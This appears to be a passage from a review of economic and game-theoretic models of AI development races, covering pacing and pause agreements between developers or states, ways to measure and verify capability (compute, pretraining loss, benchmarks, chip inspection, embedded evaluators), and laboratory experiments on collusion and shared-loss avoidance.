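In the cartel test, a larger gain from cheating, D − C, made the deal less stable. That gain doesn't matter here because rivals see a change of speed at once and can respond before the cheater earns anything extra. Stability therefore depends only on how restraint compares with competition. If developers could hide internal models, the gain from cheating would matter again.

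With the original profit formula, the grim trigger requires the same minimum hazard as the pacing strategy, (1 − g)(α − β), so it cannot sustain any deal that the pacing strategy could not. Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium, however elaborate their threats.

The threat also has a weakness that a price war lacks. Sellers who start a price war lose money for a while, but a developer that punishes a rival by racing raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin both. Soon after a breach, both firms would gain by agreeing to pace again. If each expects the other to forgive, the threat deters less than the theorem suggests.

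A riskier agreement can be more profitable than the safest one. For some parameter values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. This requires a firm's own progress to raise its profit quickly compared with the discount rate and the hazard combined. Firms negotiating only for profit might then agree on a schedule for taking risks, and outsiders would bear part of the danger.

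### Stopping for good

Firms in that model can resume development whenever they like. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. It also assumes that the danger comes only from developing the technology, so the danger ends when the last firm stops.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends. With the same profit formula and a hazard that rises with capability, it ends when the hazard reaches α. At that point a firm would stop even if its rival had already frozen, because its profit would grow no faster than the danger. So each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too. At a lower hazard, a firm that stops first gives its rival a lead.

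The two firms together would do better to stop earlier, when the hazard reaches α − β. With α = 2 and β = 1, they stop at a hazard of 2, although stopping at 1 would be best for both. The firms can easily coordinate a permanent halt in this model, but they halt late because they cannot threaten to restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of racing might support an earlier stop, but it might also prolong the race.

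They then add doubt. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and news that a rival has stopped arrives after a delay. In their main numerical example the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If the news takes two years on average, their formulas give three zones:

- Below about a 9% chance that the rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
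- From 9% to 17%, two rational firms might both stop at once or might both race forever.
- Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is too likely to hold out. If each thinks the other is as likely as not to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

This little trust is enough because the danger is so extreme. If the hazard, α and β were all a tenth as large, by the same formulas each firm would have to believe its rival is at least 33% likely to be rational.

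### Races between more teams, and between states

Models of AI races started with the question of how much safety competitors would sacrifice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), each team chooses its level of safety once. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

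Suppose capability can vary twice as much as safety, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. With five teams, the risk is 60% if they know no one's capability, and 67% whether each knows only its own or everyone's.

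More information makes things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information mostly helps because a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down in return. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond this way because they choose only once. The result is therefore a warning about sharing capability data among rivals that have no agreement, and it applies much less to sharing data to police one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later studied how uncertainty about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

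*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed, much as Tan's players do. In some versions of the model, consolidation can improve welfare. This complicates the objection that a slowdown might consolidate the industry, although a safety gain would not show that consumers benefit from consolidation.

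Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether states might ban superintelligence out of self-interest. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that they base on surveys of experts. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

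| Conditions | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which each state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call the region between the two thresholds the "trust" world, which corresponds to Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. The trust world is wide when the winner takes all and the technology is predictable. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier, and they note that this agrees with the work of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

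Unequal states can pause at different costs. Under the conditions in the first row, suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once the cost passes about 1.4, the leading state pauses whatever its rival does, but the trailing state keeps racing until the cost passes about 3.6. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader also lets its rival catch up, but the rival then joins it in pacing.

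Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. This evidence suggests an upward trend, but it does not show how close any government is to a threshold.

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Much of the difference comes from whether a player that holds back thereby lowers the risk.

| Model | Does one player's restraint lower the risk? | Result |
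|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if that player still wins | More teams add risk in most cases |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if that player still wins | A costly enough catastrophe makes a pause stable |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes, through spending on safety | More fragmented industries are more dangerous |
| Tan | No, the rival launches at the same risk | A worse disaster deters nobody |
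| Fudenberg and Koh, firms can resume | For a while if it leads, lastingly if the rival follows | Pacing is possible above one hazard, and always racing fails above another |
| Fudenberg and Koh, firms stop for good | Only if the rival stops too | Firms stop late, and may never stop if trust is low |

### When developers disagree about the danger

All these models assume that the players agree on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose instead that in the yearly example one firm puts the chance of disaster under racing at 1% and the other at 5%. The first firm values joint racing at about 110 and restraint at 100, so it refuses the deal. The second values joint racing at only about 83, so it would sign. The deal would hold if both firms believed their average estimate of 3%, but because both must agree, it depends on the less worried firm.

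In principle the worried firm could pay the sceptic to hold back, but only a narrow range of payments would work. Below about 1.31 a year the sceptic cheats, and above about 1.42 the worried firm does. At 1.35, the sceptic would earn 11.35 a year, worth 113.5, compared with about 113.1 from cheating. The worried firm would keep 8.65 a year, worth 86.5, compared with about 85.8 from cheating. If the firms disagreed slightly more, no payment would satisfy both. Paying a competitor to hold back would also be hard to defend under the antitrust rules that Felstead describes.

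A different kind of disagreement arises when each developer thinks it is the safest. Tan shows that fear of disaster can then become a reason to hurry. In the earlier example, where a launch costs 20, a player might think its own launch is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 70%. If the disaster costs 100, the player launches when the prize reaches 12.5 instead of 25. If the disaster costs 200, the player launches at once, even if the prize is worth nothing, because it expects to reduce the world's risk by launching first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". If both players think they are the safer one, both will hurry, although at most one of them can be right.

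The effect is weaker when a breach leads to a longer race. Suppose each firm in the yearly example thinks that its own racing causes a 1% yearly chance of disaster and its rival's causes another 4%. A firm that cheats expects a 1% risk in the year of the breach, but afterwards the rival races too and the risk rises to 5% a year. Cheating is worth about 88.7, well below the 100 from keeping the deal. A low opinion of a rival's safety can therefore help an agreement, because a breach would set that rival racing. The same low opinion damages an agreement when a developer expects to finish before the rival can respond.

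### Outsiders, unequal exposure and the pace of safety work

Fudenberg and Koh prove their main theorem for two firms. They note that in *Racing to Ruin* the argument for stopping extends to more than two, since each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will see it and stop in turn. This requires every firm to observe and trust every other. If a firm has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. By the trust table above, which treats the others as a single rival, that would be enough for the firm to hold back at a disaster risk of 5% a year but not at 3%.

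A developer outside the agreement causes a different problem, because some danger remains however well the members behave. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is k even when the members hold back. For the members to prefer restraint to joint racing, their own racing must add about 2.2 percentage points plus a fifth of k to that chance, or 4.2 points if k is 10%. The threshold rises with k because a firm that may be ruined anyway has less future to protect. If the outsider is at the frontier, the members' racing may add almost nothing to the risk, and then Tan's result applies to them.

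The same arithmetic applies to danger from models that already exist. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the risk remains after every firm has stopped. The faster that risk grows with further progress, the more it restrains firms, and a severe but constant risk doesn't restrain them at all. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach before developers have built anything very dangerous, although they may also be less worried then.

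A disaster also might not hurt every developer equally. If a firm with other businesses would keep half its racing profits afterwards, it prefers restraint to joint racing only when the yearly risk is above about 5.6%, compared with 2.2% for a firm that would lose everything. An accident that brought down one AI company but not the whole industry would affect the others even less. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they point out that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

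Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that safety improves at a speed g that the firms cannot change. Developers do much of the safety research themselves, so whether they can pace depends partly on how they use a slowdown. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, with α = 2 and β = 1. If a slowdown frees money and staff that raise g from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if safety research depends on access to new frontier models, a slowdown might reduce g. If g fell to 0.05, the cutoffs would be 0.95 and 1.9, and the firms would go back to racing.

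## Models of detection and the measurement of capability

Fudenberg and Koh's main result assumes that each firm immediately sees how fast the other is moving. Oil producers come fairly close to meeting this assumption, because a barrel is a standard unit and outsiders can count barrels at pipelines, ports and customs offices. Even so, price wars have broken out in ordinary cartels whose members could not tell secret cheating from weak demand. AI capability is harder to observe, because it has no agreed unit and a developer can keep its best model inside the company.

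The yearly cartel example shows what a delay does. Suppose a cheat earns D for n years before the others notice. The deal then holds only if

δ^n ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

Suppose a member gets 10 a year while everyone complies (C), 15 a year while it cheats undetected (D), and 6 a year after the deal collapses (P). With an annual discount factor of 0.9, it keeps the deal if the others would notice a breach within five years and breaks it if they would need six. If D is 30, it breaks the deal even if they would need only two years. Stability therefore depends on how quickly the others would detect a breach, which depends on what they monitor.

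Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure is a true scale of capability, on which each additional unit would mean the same improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. An agreement to "advance at half speed" needs such a scale. An agreement not to build anything stronger than a named model needs only a ranking of models, which is easier to establish but still open to dispute.

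### Training computation

AI's closest equivalent to the barrel of oil as a unit of measurement is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they ran can calculate an upper bound on it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty based on this measure. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24.

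Training computation doesn't measure how well a developer uses it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of this computation had typically been too high, according to Kaplan, even though outsiders could use the models freely.

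*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called this bad news for any agreement that relies on verifying computation, since the figure also includes the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Either way, a limit of 10^26 would not have restricted most of that year's Claude releases.

A fixed limit on computation also loosens as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a fifth each year, a developer that stays at 10^25 operations for two years can then build a model that would have taken 2.5 × 10^26 at the start, without breaking the rule. Scher and colleagues accept this and would restrict research on algorithms as well. That restriction is much harder to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a few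 chips.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring capability by pretraining loss, which reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. He admitted that publishing OpenAI's own figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

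*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to loss figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All the models were tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

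In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, gw (2026), thinks the jump came from two years of accumulated research rather than a sudden acceleration. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years, and its March model put that research into use all at once. If so, this is a problem for an agreement, because rivals watching OpenAI's loss would have seen very little while the research built up and would have learned of it only after OpenAI had finished using it.

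Kaplan mainly objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites published data showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

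A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating, because a developer might have good reasons to train on something other than predicting the next word, and its loss would then no longer be comparable.

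Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, as a first standard that others could improve. Their larger worry is that developers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in a big pretraining run. A company that later broke the agreement could use them all at once and return close to its old trend. In the cartel test, D grows as long as the agreement lasts. An oil producer with spare wells has a similar temptation, but its rivals can at least estimate how many wells it has.

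### Test scores and the length of tasks

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure the finished model, so they include the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. But the measured pace of progress depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. Indexes that combine many benchmarks also differ. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, but guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. Each developer negotiating a limit would have a reason to prefer the index on which its own progress looks slowest.

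A score also depends on how much computing the tester lets the model use on each answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes did not. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could keep a model under a limit by submitting it for testing with a small computing budget. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the test, or never submit it.

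METR's time horizon looks more like a physical unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Lewis's objection still applies, because going from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as going from 100 hours to 101. Testing also gets harder as models improve, since somebody has to write tasks longer than those the models already finish and find out how long they take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. They tested public models, so their results would not have revealed a stronger model that a developer kept private.

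### Research speed and release dates

Many supporters of a slowdown worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, which suggests measuring research speed directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These measures track the danger more closely than any test score. However, they all come from the company's own records, and a developer could understate AI's share of the research by classing its work as routine assistance.

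Access to those records doesn't settle the matter either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up research had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Release dates are the easiest measure to check because they are public, but they only cover the models a developer chooses to sell. A developer could comply with a ban on releases while using a much better internal model to build the next one, and its rivals would find out when it finally released something.

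### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh extend their pacing model to the case where an AI model becomes public a fixed time L after a firm builds it, and only then earns profit or adds to the danger. If one of two pacing firms secretly starts racing, its rival keeps pacing until it notices, then races too. Both then move at top speed, so the rival never closes the gap that opened during the lag.

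Take the earlier values, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold. Pacing is worth 0.4, and by their formula cheating is worth

1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)] × exp(−(1.5 + λ)L)

The first term is the value of a breach that nobody ever discovers. The bracket is the cost of being discovered immediately, and the last factor shrinks that cost as discovery moves further away. Setting the whole expression equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

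| Hazard | Value of a breach discovered at once | Value of a breach never discovered | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

When the hazard is 1.0 or higher, monitoring is unnecessary, because a firm that cheats is exposed to the danger it creates and earns no more than it would by pacing, even if it is never caught. Below 0.5, monitoring is useless because both firms would rather race. Between those values, whether pacing holds depends on the detection lag, and the permitted lag is short when the hazard is only just high enough to justify pacing.

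How long these lags are in years depends on the example's other assumptions. On the earlier scale of 30 years to one unit of time, the limits at 0.6 and 0.8 are about two and a half years and ten years. They are that long because profits grow slowly in that version. In a faster version, a firm's profit grows at 80% a year from its own full-speed progress and shrinks at 40% a year from its rival's, and firms discount at 60% a year. Pacing is then stable with a lag of up to about 19 months if the hazard is 0.3 a year, and up to about 8 months if it is 0.25.

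The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a hidden model is harmless until its release. An internal model doing AI research might be dangerous from the first day, which would make cheating less attractive. The second is that a secret racer can go no faster than an open one. If the hidden model sped up work on its successor, the lead would grow during the lag and the limits would be shorter. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but not certain.

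### Why the time to respond shrinks

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes a constant top speed, so a lag that is short enough at the start stays short enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of two countries that agree to pause while their stocks of chips keep growing.

Suppose computing power doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and one country is six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first supply 81% of its progress. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of a pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because it would have fewer ideas to pick up as the gap closed. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.61 months, because it would have more chips. After two years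 it would need 5.74 months, so the leader would have about half as much time to respond even though the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the countries would pay for. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 from a successful secret breakout and 1.0 if both race. These payoffs correspond to C, D and P in the cartel test, so by the same formula a breakout doesn't pay if the chance of detecting it in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This threshold is low, and a country that tried to break out anyway would have a 68% chance of success if detection were only that likely.

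Monitoring detects a breakout at an average rate of m times a month. Deterring a breakout requires a 32% chance of detecting it within a window of w months, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and monitoring reduces its payoff by 27 × m, so the pause is worthwhile only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. After 18.9 months of pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below this window, and monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout then reduces each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

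The date moves a great deal when the inputs change, in a planned pause of 36 months:

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
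| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer. Gan's simulation suggests that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by 32%, from an assumed 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6, so the countries have less incentive to break out and will pay more for monitoring. With cheaper monitoring, the limit falls at month 31.8 because after that less than 4.2 months of the pause remain, too little time for a secret program to catch up before everyone restarts.

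These dates all depend on assumed inputs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the growth rates and the six-month lag come from a scenario. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. If the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited out the whole pause, the follower would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that beats the top human experts in every field. A follower that cared only about reaching that level first would have no reason to cheat.

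The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, since it depends only on chips accumulating during a pause while the capability gap stays frozen. It also suggests that cooperation is harder for rivals with similar capability. Two countries level in capability have no window for cooperation unless a breakout needs some lead to be decisive. If the required lead is 12 months, cooperation holds until month 12.4, and if it is six months, cooperation never starts. Companies close to one another at the frontier would be nearer to this case than to Gan's main example, although they may also have less to gain from a short lead than a country has.

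The threat to restart can also fail. Under the much higher risks of the scenario that supplied Gan's inputs, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the follower win than race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation holds from then until month 10.4. Danger therefore weakens the punishment in Gan's model, while it removes the need for monitoring in Fudenberg and Koh's. The models differ because a country in Gan's model bears less danger when it alone advances, and expects to win full control if it survives.

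### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting a third party watch internal development. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

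In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to keep out secrets that might help its rivals move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

That reason for secrecy would be just as strong under an agreement. A developer has to convince its rivals that it is holding back without teaching them what it knows. Gan's monitoring cost omits this difficulty because it counts only the resources spent on inspection. An evaluator can help by publishing a verdict without the evidence. The rivals then have to trust the evaluator's judgment, which is easier when the question is whether the company started a large training run than when it is how much its research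 has sped up since last year.

Delays in publication add to the lag. In the faster version of Fudenberg and Koh's example, where pacing survived a lag of about eight months, a three-month delay would use up more than a third of it. An agreement could avoid this by requiring evaluators to report a suspected breach to the other parties immediately and publish the details later. Evaluators also see only the projects and computers that a company shows them. A company planning a breach could end their access, but doing so would warn the other parties.

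### Inspecting data centres and chips

An alternative is to monitor how companies use their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the work its chips do, recording the chip-hours, type of work, user and model. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the share of computing that went to improving capability. In their illustration, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even in that case.

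Someone then has to decide what counts as improving capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would work, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use computing power for safety and for serving customers. They accept that the narrower definition will sometimes count harmless work as capability work.

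Company logs don't cover chips that the auditors don't know exist. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find these chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Under their treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). At about 10^15 operations a second each, they would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22, the level at which it requires approval. The rule therefore blocks secret large runs far better than it blocks the secret small experiments that lead to better algorithms.

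Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to agree a pause, combines these tools. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. The pause would last from 2035 to 2040. The agreement in Gan's example breaks down after less than two years, so a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing or a larger gain from cooperation.

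Monitoring could also be built into AI chips. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small extra processor, sealed in with each chip, that could produce checkable statements about what the chip had done. Rival countries would have to trust the processor's design. They could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or fit two processors, one from each side, and require their outputs to match. Inspectors would also have to oversee the factories and keep a registry of chips, factories and data centres.

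Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random one in every thousand finished devices. If a country had slipped in 1,000 tampered devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but with 100 the chance would be under 10%. A secret training run would need many tampered chips, but stealing a finished model might need only one. Existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough for this, and chips already sold without the processor would still need tracking in other ways. The system is aimed mainly at states and would take time to build, so companies that wanted to pause next month would have to rely on logs and evaluators.

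### Whether a stop is easier to check than a speed limit

A pause avoids some of the measurement problem, because checking that a developer is doing no frontier training doesn't require measuring capability, and one large training run proves a breach. Under a speed limit, the same run might be allowed, and an honest developer might seem to cheat because its algorithms had improved more than it expected. Such false alarms could set off a race that nobody wanted.

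An AI pause would rarely be a complete stop. Customers would keep using existing models, so the chips would still be running, and inspectors would have to distinguish that use from training. Safety research would also continue, and some of it looks like capability research. Irving distinguishes between a narrow and a wide pause. Auditors could check a narrow pause on frontier training runs fairly easily, but it would leave algorithmic research untouched. A wide pause would cover that research too, but would require policing small experiments.

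A pause is also more sensitive than a partial limit to small amounts of cheating. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of computing, as in Gan's model, and a company normally puts 66% of its computing into capability research. If auditors miss 6% of its computing during a full pause, the company can continue that research at 30% of normal speed. If the agreement instead allows capability research to use 20% of the company's computing, the same 6% would raise its speed from 55% of normal to 63%. For a pause to be safer, its auditors would have to miss much less computing than auditors of a partial limit. They probably would, since they would only have to detect capability research, without measuring how much there was.

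That advantage is greatest at the start. In Gan's example, a hidden program that begins on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, while one that begins two years later needs less than six. Auditors who took eight months to find a hidden program would be in time in the first case and too late in the second.

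## Laboratory experiments on collusion and on avoiding a shared loss

Every model so far assumes that firms choose the action with the highest payoff. Experimenters can test whether people behave that way because they set the payoffs themselves. They can also separate two motives that a real slowdown mixes, by paying some groups for holding back and threatening others with a loss if they fail to hold back.

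### Holding back output for profit

In the usual experiment on quotas, each participant runs an imaginary firm and repeatedly chooses how much to produce, knowing that the price falls as total output rises. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001, journal version 2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler ran such markets with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules and without communication. Pairs managed some collusion, groups of three tended to produce what competing firms would, and groups of four or five never colluded.

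The repeated-game test predicts a much gentler decline. In the invented market where the price is 24 minus total sales, the discount factor needed to hold a deal rises from 0.53 with two sellers to only 0.61 with four and 0.64 with five. A patient group of four should therefore manage nearly as well as a pair. But the test assumes that the sellers have settled on the same deal, which four people who can't talk probably have trouble doing.

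Later experiments mostly found the same pattern, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. In one of them, Waichman and colleagues tested managers as well as students. Pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers.

### What talking adds

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested the effect of communication on pricing with 168 students at the University of Exeter. In groups of two, four, six or eight, each seller set a price between 0 and 100, with no production costs. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 customers and the others earned nothing. In one phase the sellers chose prices without communicating, and in the other they could first exchange typed messages for a minute. Their promises were not binding, but they all saw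 every price after each period. The two phases lasted 29 and 24 periods, and students earned £13.71 on average.

If n sellers share the market equally, each gets 1/n of the profit. A seller who undercuts the others takes all of it for one period, and then competition drives profit to zero. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is therefore (n − 1)/n. In the experiment, the chance that play continued for another period served as the discount factor. It was 5/6, or about 0.83, after the first 20 periods.

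| Sellers | Discount factor needed | Average price in silence | Average price with talk | Chance per period of returning to 100 once the price was below 99 (with talk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 1% |

Talk raised prices in all 24 of these markets, and it helped groups of four the most. Talk is not a factor in the repeated-game test, because it changes no payoffs. Groups of eight did better than the test allows, since they needed a discount factor of 0.88 and had only 0.83. However, their prices slipped over time, to an average of about 39 in the last five periods.

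The last column is relevant to how an agreement recovers from a breach. Once a group of eight had lost the top price, it almost never regained it, even though its members could discuss the matter every period. Forgiving too easily weakens the threat of punishment, but the larger groups had the opposite problem of rarely restoring cooperation.

Some groups of four talked first and then played in silence. Their average price in the silent phase was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Groups that played two silent phases averaged under 6 in the second, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.055, with six markets on each side), but it suggests that an understanding can outlast the conversations that produced it. If AI developers reached an understanding in safety talks, stopping the talks might not end it.

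The number of sellers may matter even less when firms choose quantities. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets with two, four and six firms. When firms could not communicate, pairs colluded more easily than larger groups, but the number of firms made no significant difference once they could send written messages.

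For a slowdown among four or five developers, these results suggest that an explicit agreement would work better than unspoken mutual restraint. In the markets tested, sellers saw any undercutting at once and could measure it exactly.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In the disaster experiments, participants give up money to keep the whole group from losing more. The best-known design comes from Milinski and colleagues (2008), and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats it. Each member of a group of six starts with €40 and puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, all six keep their remaining money. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

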